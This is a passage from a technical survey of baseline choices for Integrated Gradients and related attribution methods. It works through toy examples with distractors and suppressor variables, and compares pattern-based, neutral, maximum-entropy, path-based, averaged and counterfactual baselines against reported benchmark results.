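The signal is the part of the input that varies with the target, here the voice. The distractor is the part that carries no information about the target but that the model must cancel, here the hum. Both terms go back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe, Meinecke and others. In vector form, the input is $x=a_s\,y+a_d\,e$, with signal direction $a_s=(1,0)$ and distractor direction $a_d=(1,1)$. To recover $y$ exactly, the weights must satisfy

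$$w\cdot a_s=1,\qquad w\cdot a_d=0 .$$

With two features, the condition on the distractor alone fixes the direction of the weights. If the second microphone picks up the hum at half strength, $a_d=(1,0.5)$ and the weights become $(1,-2)$, so the microphone that never hears the voice gets the larger weight. If instead the first microphone picks up the voice at double strength, the weights shrink to $(0.5,-0.5)$ but keep their direction. A reader can learn from the weights how the model extracts the voice, but needs data to find out which microphones pick it up.

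This argument holds only if the features share noise. If the noise is independent across features and equally strong in each, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the smallest weights with $w\cdot a_s=1$ point along the signal. Experiments would have to determine whether a trained network is more like the microphones or the independent-noise case.

### Subtracting the signal from the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, write the reference point for a linear model as

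$$x_0 = x - a\,(w\cdot x),\qquad a=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[x,y]}{w\cdot\operatorname{cov}[x,y]} .$$

The vector $a$, called the pattern, lists how strongly each feature varies with the output, scaled so that $w\cdot a=1$. Because of this scaling, the output at $x_0$ is always zero. The $y$ in the formula is the model's own output, so estimating $a$ requires inputs but no labels. The same paper reports that shifting all the inputs by a constant doesn't change the attributions from this reference point.

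For the microphones, the covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is the variance of $y$, and the covariance of $x_2$ with $y$ is zero because the hum is independent of the voice. This gives $a=(1,0)$ and

$$x_0=(7,5)-2\times(1,0)=(5,5),$$

which is what the microphones would have recorded at that moment without the voice. The table compares IG from this baseline with IG from three others, assuming that the voice averages 0 and the hum averages 3 in the training data.

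| Baseline | Baseline input | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0, 0) | 7 | −5 |
| Training mean | (3, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| Signal removed ($x_0$) | (5, 5) | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong part removed | (7, 7) | 0 | 2 |

A training-mean baseline does not remove the distractor, because the hum in this recording is 2 above its average and that excess stays in both attributions. EG gives the same numbers, as it does for every linear model. Either method removes the distractor only if the hum is at its average level.

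The last baseline attributes the whole output to the microphone that never picks up the voice. The output is zero at all four baselines, so the advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero doesn't help choose among them. All four sets of attributions also add up to 2 and satisfy the other IG axioms. The covariance can be used to distinguish the baselines.

The second microphone gets zero attribution with $x_0$ because it matches the baseline. The dark pixel got zero with a black baseline for the same reason, but here the zero is intentional.

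### A pattern for every neuron

A deep network has no single weight vector, so PatternAttribution, the method that Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues built on this idea, gives each neuron its own reference point. It extends deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs. PatternAttribution works as follows:

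1. Run training examples through the network and record each neuron's inputs and its output before the ReLU.
2. Compute the pattern $a$ for each neuron.
3. To explain a prediction, start from the output score and go backwards as if computing a gradient, but replace each weight $w_i$ with $w_ia_i$.

PatternNet, a companion method, replaces the weights with the pattern alone. Instead of attributions, it produces an estimate, such as a picture, of the signal in the input.

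Neurons followed by a ReLU need a different formula, because their weights only have to cancel the distractor for inputs that make the neuron fire. The pattern for those inputs is

$$a_+=\frac{\mathbb E_+[xy]-\mathbb E_+[x]\,\mathbb E[y]}{w\cdot\big(\mathbb E_+[xy]-\mathbb E_+[x]\,\mathbb E[y]\big)},$$

where $\mathbb E_+$ averages over inputs with $y>0$ and $\mathbb E$ averages over all inputs. Suppose a neuron with weights $(1,-1)$ sees $(1+e,\,e)$ half of the time and $(e,\,1+e)$ the other half, where $e$ is a shared background that averages zero. The neuron fires only in the first case, when the second input is pure distractor. The linear formula mixes the two cases and gives $a=(0.5,-0.5)$, so each input gets half of the credit. The ReLU formula gives $a_+=(1,0)$, and all the credit goes to the first input.

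Because PatternAttribution works neuron by neuron, its attributions depend on how the network is built. Suppose a network first computes $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_1$ from the microphone readings and then outputs $2h_2-h_1$, which still equals $x_1-x_2$. If voice and hum have equal variance, the pattern for $h_1$ is $(0.6,0.4)$, and the attributions for the input $(7,5)$ become $(2.8,-0.8)$ instead of $(2,0)$. PatternAttribution therefore violates implementation invariance, and in this version of the network it gives a nonzero attribution to the microphone that picks up only hum. It also provides no single baseline image that a user could look at or pass to IG.

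### Measuring the patterns on VGG-16

To test the patterns, Kindermans and colleagues checked how much information about a neuron's output remains in the part of its input that an estimator labels as distractor. If $S(x)$ is the estimated signal, their quality measure is

$$\rho(S)=1-\max_v\,\operatorname{corr}\big(w\cdot x,\;v\cdot(x-S(x))\big).$$

The vector $v$ gives the best linear reconstruction of the output from the remainder. For the microphones, subtracting the voice leaves only hum, so $\rho=1$. The rule behind the baseline $(7,7)$ leaves the voice in both readings, so $\rho$ is only 0.29 if voice and hum have equal variance.

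They applied the measure to VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense layers. They fitted the patterns on half of the ImageNet training images and $v$ on the other half, then computed $\rho$ on 50,000 validation images. Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs. Assuming that the signal lies along the weights worked to some extent in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The fitted patterns scored much higher throughout, and the ReLU version did best in the dense layers.

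This is good evidence that the weights in VGG-16 mostly don't point along the signal, but weaker evidence that the patterns are right, because the patterns are fitted to remove the correlation that $\rho$ measures. The measure also can't score an all-zero reference point, which treats the entire input as signal and leaves no remainder.

In a second experiment, Kindermans and colleagues tested whole heat maps. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced up to 100 of them with their mean colour in order of attribution, and tracked the network's confidence. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the ReLU patterns. The linear patterns had removed far more of the correlation than the weights when measured neuron by neuron. But they did worse than both the weights and an all-zero reference point in this test, so a good score on individual neurons evidently doesn't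 guarantee a good heat map.

### Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

PatternAttribution uses a modified gradient at the input only, so it has the saturation problem that IG was designed to solve. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, demonstrate this by feeding noisy inputs like the microphone readings into the saturated function from the first section:

$$F(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

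The input $(7,5)$ lies on the plateau, where the output is 1 and the gradient is zero. PatternAttribution gives $(0,0)$. IG from an all-zero baseline gives $(3.5,-2.5)$, so it assigns attribution to the first microphone but also to the hum in the second.

Their combined method, PGIG, keeps IG's path but computes the gradients with the weights that PatternAttribution uses:

$$\mathrm{PGIG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial^{(p)}F\big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\big)}{\partial^{(p)}x_i}.$$

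The superscript $(p)$ marks a backward pass in which $w_ia_i$ replaces each weight $w_i$. In the example, this modified gradient is $(1,0)$ on the first half of the path and zero on the second. PGIG therefore attributes $3.5$ to the first microphone, despite the plateau, and $0$ to the second.

PGIG loses several of IG's properties, however. For a linear model, Schwarzenberg and Castle show that it multiplies each IG attribution by the feature's pattern value, which has these consequences:

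- *Completeness* fails. For the linear microphone model, PGIG from an all-zero baseline gives $(7,0)$, while the output is 2. The other 5 is hum in the first microphone.
- *Sensitivity(a)* fails for any feature with a pattern value of zero. Schwarzenberg and Castle accept this, since ignoring such features is the purpose of the method.
- *Implementation invariance* also fails. They leave this question to future work, but the two-layer version of the microphone model settles it: PGIG gives $(9.8,-2)$ there and $(7,0)$ for the one-layer version.

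PGIG still leaves the choice of baseline $x'$ to the user, and a constant baseline still has its blind spot. Suppose the voice is 2 and the hum is $-2$, as can happen with sound pressure. The linear model then receives $(0,-2)$ and again outputs 2. With an all-zero baseline, PGIG gives $(0,0)$, because the first microphone's reading matches the baseline. Ordinary IG gives $(0,2)$, crediting only the microphone without the voice. Only $x_0$, which is $(-2,-2)$ for this input, gives $(2,0)$. PGIG changes the gradients, so it can remove the credit for a pure distractor feature but not the distractor inside a feature that also carries signal.

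PGIG nevertheless did best in an image-degradation experiment. Schwarzenberg and Castle compared it with nine other gradient-based methods and a random order, using VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and confidence fell fastest with PGIG. PatternAttribution and EG came next, closely matched with several other methods. IG did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the input, ahead of only the plain gradient and the random order. Both ways of bringing data into the explanation therefore beat ordinary IG in this test. Schwarzenberg and Castle caution that the ranking may change with the settings of methods that have adjustable parameters, and that researchers dispute whether degradation tests measure the quality of an explanation.

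### True to the model or true to the data

Statisticians call a feature like the second microphone a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but it improves predictions when a model combines it with another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then subtracts the typical blood pressure for the patient's age from the measured value, which makes age a suppressor. IG from a zero or mean baseline will usually give age a non-zero attribution.

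Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Their main reason is that people can misread explanations. A doctor who sees that age is important may conclude that age affects the disease, or may know that it doesn't and reject a good model. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, and the attribution looks the same in both cases. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all, since in the microphone example the output equals the voice and is statistically independent of the second reading.

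The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, and that this model depends on $x_2$. If the second microphone fails and reads 0, the output jumps from 2 to 7, which an engineer would not have expected from the attributions $(2,0)$.

The two sides disagree about what it means for a feature to change. A louder hum raises both readings and leaves the output the same, but a change in the second reading alone changes the output. The data side considers changes that can occur in the training data, while the model side considers changes to one input at a time. Both describe the model accurately, so the choice depends on whether the user expects the relationship between the features to hold.

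A related dispute concerns the Shapley value, which requires a rule for filling in missing features. The marginal version uses values from the data regardless of which features are already present, while the conditional version uses values that typically occur with those features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends choosing between them by purpose. For applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction, the marginal version was better at finding changes that alter the prediction. For a biological dataset, where the aim was to discover real relationships, the conditional version found more of the true features when the model was sparse. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives similar advice, but warns that the marginal version tests the model on combinations of features that may be physically impossible.

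However, the conditional Shapley value does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues' requirement. Suppose the voice and the hum are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance. For the input $(7,5)$, the best guess of the output is 3.5 given only the first reading and 0 given only the second. Averaging each reading's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives attributions of $(2.75,-0.75)$. This is much closer to $(2,0)$ than the marginal result of $(7,-5)$, but conditioning on the data still leaves the suppressor with some credit.

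Haufe and colleagues accept that some users, such as a developer who wants to find and delete unused features, need a model-side explanation. They object to using one attribution for every purpose. That seems right, and for IG it means that the choice between $x_0$ and a fixed baseline depends on what the user wants to know. $x_0$ would suit someone looking for biomarkers, but not someone checking what happens when a sensor breaks.

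### Benchmarks with suppressor variables

Several benchmarks treat the data side's definition as correct. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated 8-by-8-pixel images with the signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners and the distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Any importance assigned to the right half therefore counted as a mistake. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each method's scores separated signal pixels from the rest.

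When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Wilming and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation but not IG. On a linear model, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies each weight by the input value, as IG does with an all-zero baseline. This rule scored moderately and gave more importance to the corner with only distractor than to the corner with only signal. A mean baseline would have done about the same, because the mean of these images is close to zero.

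PatternAttribution's near-perfect score needs some qualification, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if its signal pattern is non-zero, and PatternAttribution estimates that pattern directly. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that its maps for single images barely resembled the images and closely matched its average map. For a linear model, the attribution of feature $i$ is $w_ia_i(w\cdot x)$, so every input gets the same map, multiplied by the model's output for that input. Removing the distractor in this way also removes nearly everything specific to the individual input.

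In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) replaced the images with two features, one informative and one a suppressor, with correlated noise. In one setting, the correlation is 0.8 and the best possible classifier has weights of about $(0.70,-0.71)$, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. They prove that the pattern gives the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero, and they claim that IG gives it a non-zero attribution whatever the baseline.

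The claim about IG is too strong. It relies on a formula with squared terms, $\tfrac{w_j}{2}\big(x_j^2-x_j'^2\big)$, but IG on a linear model is $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$. This is zero for the suppressor whenever it has the same value in the baseline and the input, as it does with $x_0$. For zero and mean baselines, the conclusion holds for nearly every input. So IG fails this test because of the choice of baseline, and can pass with a different one.

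Results are less clear for non-linear problems. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in 64-by-64-pixel images and tested 16 methods, including IG with an all-zero baseline. Smoothing the background noise correlates neighbouring pixels, which turns background pixels into suppressors. The smoothing lowered scores in most cases. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that uses the same kind of data, also notes this effect. No method was best overall. With correlated backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignores the model beat nearly all of the methods on two of the four tasks.

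PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task. They did best on an XOR task, in which both figures always appear and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. The signs balance out across that dataset, so with noise backgrounds the all-zero baseline is also the mean baseline, and PatternAttribution beat IG with either baseline. But the pattern methods did worse when the figures moved and rotated from image to image, probably because they learn an average pattern from the training data, and little of a figure remains in the average when its position varies.

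For some models, a baseline without the signal exists but the covariance formula can't produce it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes three features, $x=(s_1+d,\;s_2-d,\;d)$, where the class depends on the sign of $s_1s_2$ and $d$ is a distractor. The model $F(x)=(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$ computes $s_1s_2$. With $s_1=1$, $s_2=3$ and $d=2$, the input is $(3,1,2)$ and the output is 3. IG from an all-zero baseline gives $(4.5,0.5,-2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ receives a nonzero attribution. IG from the baseline $(2,-2,2)$, which keeps the distractor and removes both signals, gives $(1.5,1.5,0)$.

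But if the three sources are independent and have zero mean, every feature has zero covariance with the output, and the formula for $a$ becomes zero divided by zero. PatternAttribution may avoid this in a deep network, because individual neurons can respond to simpler parts of the problem. PatternLocal, introduced in the 2025 paper, adapts the pattern idea to non-linear models and correctly gives $x_3$ zero importance in this example.

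## Baselines fitted to the model's output: neutral, maximum-entropy and counterfactual inputs

The covariance baseline for the two microphones gives an output of zero, but so do infinitely many other inputs, and the covariance only helps to choose among them. Several researchers start from the output instead. They decide what the model should predict at the baseline, for example "undecided", and then look for an input that produces this prediction. With $f_0$ for the chosen prediction, they look for an $x'$ with

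$$F(x')=f_0 .$$

By completeness, the attributions then add up to $F(x)-f_0$, so the user knows which difference they explain.

This condition fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. The two-pixel model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-x_2)$ outputs 0 whenever the first pixel is black or the second is white. For the input $(1,0)$, the baseline $(0,b)$ gives the attributions $(1-\tfrac b2,\ \tfrac b2)$, and the baseline $(a,1)$ gives $(\tfrac{1-a}2,\ \tfrac{1+a}2)$. As $a$ and $b$ range from 0 to 1, these attributions cover every split from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

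Large networks leave even more freedom. A photograph at the usual ImageNet size has 150,528 colour values, while a prescribed prediction over 1,000 classes imposes only 999 conditions on them. If one image meets the conditions, a vast number of others typically do too, including some that make bad baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 about a microscope picture with a tiny perturbation against the class "elephant". The picture has the required score but is full of signal. An input can also be neutral because strong evidence for and against a class cancels out. Every method of this kind therefore needs a second rule for choosing among the inputs with the right output.

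### Neutral inputs at a decision threshold

People often use a model to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, set $f_0$ to the threshold at which the decision changes and call this threshold the neutrality value. They use 0.5 for a classifier that outputs a probability.

To choose one input at the threshold, they put every feature at an equally favourable point of its own distribution. For a single-layer model with weights $\theta_j$, the candidates are

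$$x^p_j=\begin{cases}C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if }\theta_j>0\\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{if }\theta_j\le 0,\end{cases}$$

where $C_j^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the data for feature $j$ falls below. At $p=0$ every feature has its least favourable value, and at $p=1$ its most favourable one. If the distributions and the activation function are continuous, the output rises continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so some $p$ hits the threshold. The search starts at $p=0$ and raises $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough.

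Suppose a bank's score is income minus debt, each spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the bank lends above a score of 4. Solving $10p-10(1-p)=4$ gives $p=0.7$, so the baseline has an income of 7 and a debt of 3. An applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 5 scores 1. IG from this baseline gives income $-1$ and debt $-2$, which explains why the score is 3 below the threshold. IG from the mean applicant, $(5,5)$, gives income $+1$ and debt 0, which explains why the score is above average but not why the bank refused the loan.

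Deep networks have no such simple ordering of inputs. Izzo and colleagues work backwards from the output, using the neutral value for one neuron to set the target values for the neurons below it. These neurons generally need different inputs, so the method copies the neurons and gives each copy in the first hidden layer its own baseline. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output gets 100 baselines, and the number grows exponentially with depth. The method therefore doesn't produce a single neutral input that a user could pass to IG. Izzo and colleagues tested their baseline only with Shapley values.

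They tested it on 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features and on a dataset of credit card clients with 23 features. As they replaced features with their baseline values, only the neutral baseline made the classifier's confidence fall steadily to zero on both. But the neutral baseline reaches zero by definition, since the fully replaced input lies on the decision boundary. They also retrained the model without the top-ranked features, a test that has no built-in bias towards their baseline. In this test, sampling baselines from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. The neutral baseline makes the total attribution easier to interpret, but there is little evidence that it ranks the features better.

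### The input with the most uncertain prediction

The entropy of a prediction, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, measures how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines the baseline as the input with the highest entropy:

$$x'=\arg\max_x H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(F(x))\big),$$

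where the softmax turns the network's raw scores, its logits, into probabilities. Tan argues that black images are uninformative to people and average images are uninformative about the dataset, but neither need be uninformative to the model. A black image is very informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones.

Gradient ascent on the pixel values finds the baseline without using any training examples. The same baseline can be used for all of a network's predictions, but a network with different weights needs a new search. In the tests below, Tan simplified the search by giving all features the same value, so the search only had to find one number.

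Tan first built small tabular datasets in which only certain features determine the label, trained a two-layer network to perfect accuracy on each, and ran IG from every baseline value in the valid range. The attributions came closest to the known answer when the baseline was near the value with the highest entropy. Constant and random baselines did clearly worse.

For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, nobody knows the correct attributions, so Tan combined the maps of several explanation methods into a substitute. On two networks, the baseline value whose attributions best matched this substitute was almost the same as the value at the entropy peak, which was near zero. On two others, whose peaks were far from zero, the best values shifted towards the peak but did not closely match it. This could plausibly explain why zero baselines sometimes work. However, agreement with other explanation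 methods is weak evidence of correctness, and a search over one number can't show what happens when every pixel can vary.

Equal probabilities are also a strange starting point when the classes differ greatly in size. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a baseline prediction of 50 per cent is alarmingly high. The attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 10 per cent then sum to a negative number, even though that risk is five times the average.

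### FRInGe: a path through predictions

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, keep the uniform prediction as the target but don't look for a baseline input in advance. They plan a route from the current prediction $p_0$ to the uniform prediction $q$, then change the image step by step so that its prediction follows the route. The final image serves as the baseline.

The route is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart statistically. Taking square roots of the probabilities puts every distribution on a sphere, where the shortest route is an arc:

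$$s(\alpha)=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_0}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q},\qquad \theta=\arccos\big(\sqrt{p_0}\cdot\sqrt{q}\big).$$

Squaring the entries of $s(\alpha)$ recovers the probabilities. With two classes, a route from 99 per cent to 50 per cent passes through about 82 per cent at its midpoint, whereas a straight line would pass through 74.5 per cent.

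The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the arc into $T$ waypoints and start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint.
3. Turn this gradient into a direction of change, taking into account how sensitive the prediction is to each direction and penalising rough, speckled changes.
4. Take a step in that direction, with limits on how far the prediction and the pixels may move.
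5. Multiply the gradient of the explained class's logit by the change in each pixel, and add up these products over all the steps.
6. Reverse the sign, so that the attributions describe the change from the end point back to the image.

The attributions add up to the difference in model output between the original image and the end point, apart from numerical error, but the prediction at the end point may not be uniform. Limiting pixel changes usually increases the divergence from uniform, and even without that limit it averaged 2.4 on ResNet-50. A prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes would have the same divergence.

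Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on ImageNet photographs and six networks. Their deletion score blurs the top-ranked pixels instead of blanking them out, and their insertion score measures how fast confidence recovers as one restores those pixels to a blurred image. A third score, magnitude alignment, also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. These are some of the results for ResNet-18:

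| Method | Magnitude alignment (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| Expected gradients | 0.423 | 0.398 | 0.165 |
| BlurIG | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.095 |

FRInGe beat all ten outside methods on magnitude alignment for five of the six networks. BlurIG, which replaces IG's straight path with gradual blurring, had the best insertion and deletion scores among those ten on every network, possibly because the tests also use blur. FRInGe-B is a version that needs less computation because it only compares the explained class with all the others combined. Its target gives the explained class a probability of 1 in 1,000, close to the near-zero score that Sundararajan and colleagues originally recommended.

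The full method is slow, which is a serious drawback. It took 55 seconds to explain one ResNet-18 prediction, compared with 2.9 seconds for IG with 300 steps. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe partly by its insertion and deletion scores, on some of the images they used for the comparison.

### Averaging over real inputs with a neutral prediction

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, sets $f_0$ to the best prediction one could make without knowing anything about the case. For regression this is the average outcome, and for classification it is the frequency of each class, so the disease model's neutral prediction is 2 per cent. Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) averages IG over all realistic inputs with this prediction:

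$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,X')\ \big|\ F(X')=f_0\big].$$

The random input $X'$ follows the data distribution. Few training examples have exactly the neutral prediction, so in practice the method gives more weight to those that come close:

1. For each training example, compute the gap $r_j=F(x^{(j)})-f_0$.
2. Assign weights $q_j$ proportional to $\exp\big(-\tfrac12(r_j/\tau)^2\big)$, where the bandwidth $\tau$ is, for example, the fifth percentile of the absolute gaps.
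3. Adjust the weights so that the weighted average prediction is exactly $f_0$, using $w_j=q_j\big(1-\mu(r_j-\mu)/\sigma^2\big)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the weighted mean and variance of the gaps.
4. Run IG from the examples and average the attributions with the weights $w_j$.

Suppose three training examples have gaps of $-1$, 0 and 2, and $\tau=1$. The adjustment changes their weights from 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08 to 0.26, 0.61 and 0.13, so the weighted gaps sum to zero. If the formula produces a negative weight, a numerical optimiser has to find the adjustment instead.

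Hentschel shows the difference from other baselines with the model $F(x)=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. The average outcome is 2, but the model outputs only 1 for the mean input $(0,0)$. The attributions for that input are:

| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| CIG | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

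The mean baseline gives both features zero attribution, because the input equals the baseline. EG attributes the whole shortfall to $x_1$, because $(x_1-1)^2$ is 1 here and averages 2 in the data. CIG attributes part of it to $x_2$, because inputs with a neutral prediction tend to have an above-average $x_2$.

EG's difference from CIG is a bias, as Hentschel calls it, only if the user wants to estimate CIG. CIG's gain in precision depends less on what the user wants to estimate. In this example, the variance of attributions across baselines is 3.8 times as high under EG as under CIG, so EG needs 3.8 times as many baselines to estimate its own average equally well.

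On small images of handwritten digits, the median ratio was only 1.08. The average importance of each pixel under CIG correlated at 0.99 with both EG and the mean baseline, but at 0.75 with a black baseline. Explanations of individual images differed more, and CIG and EG agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55 per cent of the test images.

In this experiment, the classifier was right on 98.1 per cent of the test images, and its average log loss of 0.062 corresponds to a probability of about 94 per cent for the correct digit. Few real digits can therefore have produced ten nearly equal probabilities. The reference set must consist largely of confidently classified digits whose scores average out to neutral, but the method is meant to compare the input with images that are uninformative to the model.

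Regression suits the method better, because many examples can have predictions near the average. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, CIG's overall feature importances had a correlation of 0.996 with EG's, although the two methods disagreed on the most important feature for roughly one house in five or six. CIG took 1.5 seconds for 1,000 houses and EG took 18.7, mainly because CIG kept about 120 baselines and EG used 1,000. None of the three experiments tests whether CIG's attributions describe the model better.

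### Counterfactual baselines from a generative model

A counterfactual is a version of the input with the smallest meaningful change that alters the prediction, such as a chest X-ray with the signs of disease removed. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) describes how MedXGAN, an earlier method for medical images, produces a counterfactual to use as the IG baseline. MedXGAN trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) together with the classifier. The GAN learns to produce realistic images from short lists of numbers called latent codes. MedXGAN then changes the image's code until the classifier's output for the edited image is about zero.

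The edited image serves as the baseline $x'$. Instead of fading one image into the other, the method moves in small steps between their latent codes and generates a realistic image $x^k$ at each step. Latent Integrated Gradients then computes

$$\mathrm{LIG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i^k}.$$

This formula generally loses completeness, because equal steps in the latent code can change the pixels by unequal amounts. Suppose the images between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are $(\alpha^2,\,1-\alpha^2)$. For the two-pixel model, the gradients are then $\alpha^2$ and $-\alpha^2$, which average $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac13$. The attributions are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which sum to $\tfrac23$, although the output rises by 1. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel change in its own step, as FRInGe does, would restore completeness.

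Sobieski and Biecek find the counterfactual without access to the classifier's internals. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code of typically 512 numbers and can rebuild the image from it. The aim is to lower

$$f(\tilde x)+\lambda\,s(x,\tilde x),$$

where $s$ measures how different the edited image $\tilde x$ looks from the original. They generate many variants of a single image, record the classifier's outputs, and train a small network to predict both terms from the code. The gradient of this small network gives a direction for editing, and a search along the direction finds the best step size. The same direction also works on other images in the dataset. They report better counterfactuals than the best earlier method of this kind on a set of celebrity faces. That supports the quality of the baseline images, but it isn't evidence that the attributions are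 right.

*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) also integrates between the input and a counterfactual, but it constructs the counterfactual by matching the network's internal representations. In Martino and Tschiatschek's comparison on ResNet-18, IG2 scored 0.369 on insertion, below IG's 0.415, and about the same as IG on deletion. Its maps were the most concentrated in the comparison, so a concentrated map evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking of pixels.

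### What keeps the search away from adversarial inputs

In one example from FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek followed the plain gradient of the mismatch, and the entropy of the prediction changed substantially while the image still looked almost the same. An optimiser that starts from the input can evidently change the prediction without removing anything a person would recognise as evidence.

A linear model shows what this does to the attributions. The nearest input with an output of zero is $x'=x-w\,(w\cdot x)/\lVert w\rVert^2$, and IG from there gives

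$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,(w\cdot x).$$

On a linear model, using the nearest neutral input as the baseline gives every input the same map, scaled by the model's output for that input. PatternAttribution does this too, but here the map depends only on the weights. For the microphone readings $(7,5)$, the nearest neutral input is $(6,6)$, and each microphone gets an attribution of 1. The method is the covariance method with the weights in place of the pattern. That substitution did little better than chance in the higher layers of VGG-16.

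FRInGe's defence is its penalty on rough changes to the image. Without it, FRInGe did worse than ordinary IG on both insertion and deletion for all six networks, scoring 0.347 and 0.207 respectively on ResNet-18. A uniform prediction and a carefully planned path were therefore not enough to improve on IG, and most of the improvement seems to come from the preference for smooth images. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned the two versions separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect perfectly. Smoothness is also an assumption about photographs, and tabular data such as patient records would need a different one.

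The other methods rely on different restrictions, which we can compare using the microphone example. Suppose the model decides whether a voice is present, with an output of zero meaning it is undecided, and that voice and hum vary symmetrically around averages of 0 and 3, respectively.

| Method | How it chooses among inputs with the right output | Data it needs besides the model | Attributions for (7, 5) |
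|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral input | Equally favourable value for every feature | Distribution of each feature | (4, −2) |
| Maximum entropy, one value | Same value $c$ for every feature | None | $(7-c,\ c-5)$ for any $c$ |
| FRInGe without the penalty | Follows the gradient from the input | None | (1, 1) |
| CIG | Averages over real examples | Training examples | (4, −2) |
| Counterfactual, ideal generator | Smallest realistic edit | Enough images to train a generator | (2, 0) |

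Izzo and colleagues' search adjusts only one number, so the baseline it finds can't contain a hidden perturbation, at least in a single-layer model. But the search sets each feature separately, so it can combine values that never occur together.

Tan's one-value search is restricted in the same way, but it can't single out a baseline here because every input with equal readings has maximum entropy. The version that varies every pixel has no explicit protection against unrealistic inputs. Tan argues that it preserves the relationships between features because the model learned them from data. But a classifier learns which inputs belong to which class, not which inputs are realistic, and adversarial images exploit this gap.

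CIG avoids the problem most directly because it never creates an input. But for users who must show a single baseline, Hentschel suggests an artificial one, the neutral input closest to the data mean. Hentschel concedes that this input may be unrealistic. For an image network, it could well be the mean image with an invisible perturbation.

A generator offers similar protection if it produces only realistic images. It is also the only approach in the table that singles out $(2,0)$, provided it has learned to change the voice without changing the hum. A poor generator might change both, and the hum would then receive credit. The one-value search also allows $(2,0)$, at $c=5$, but gives no reason to prefer that value of $c$ to any other.

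### Is there one correct baseline?

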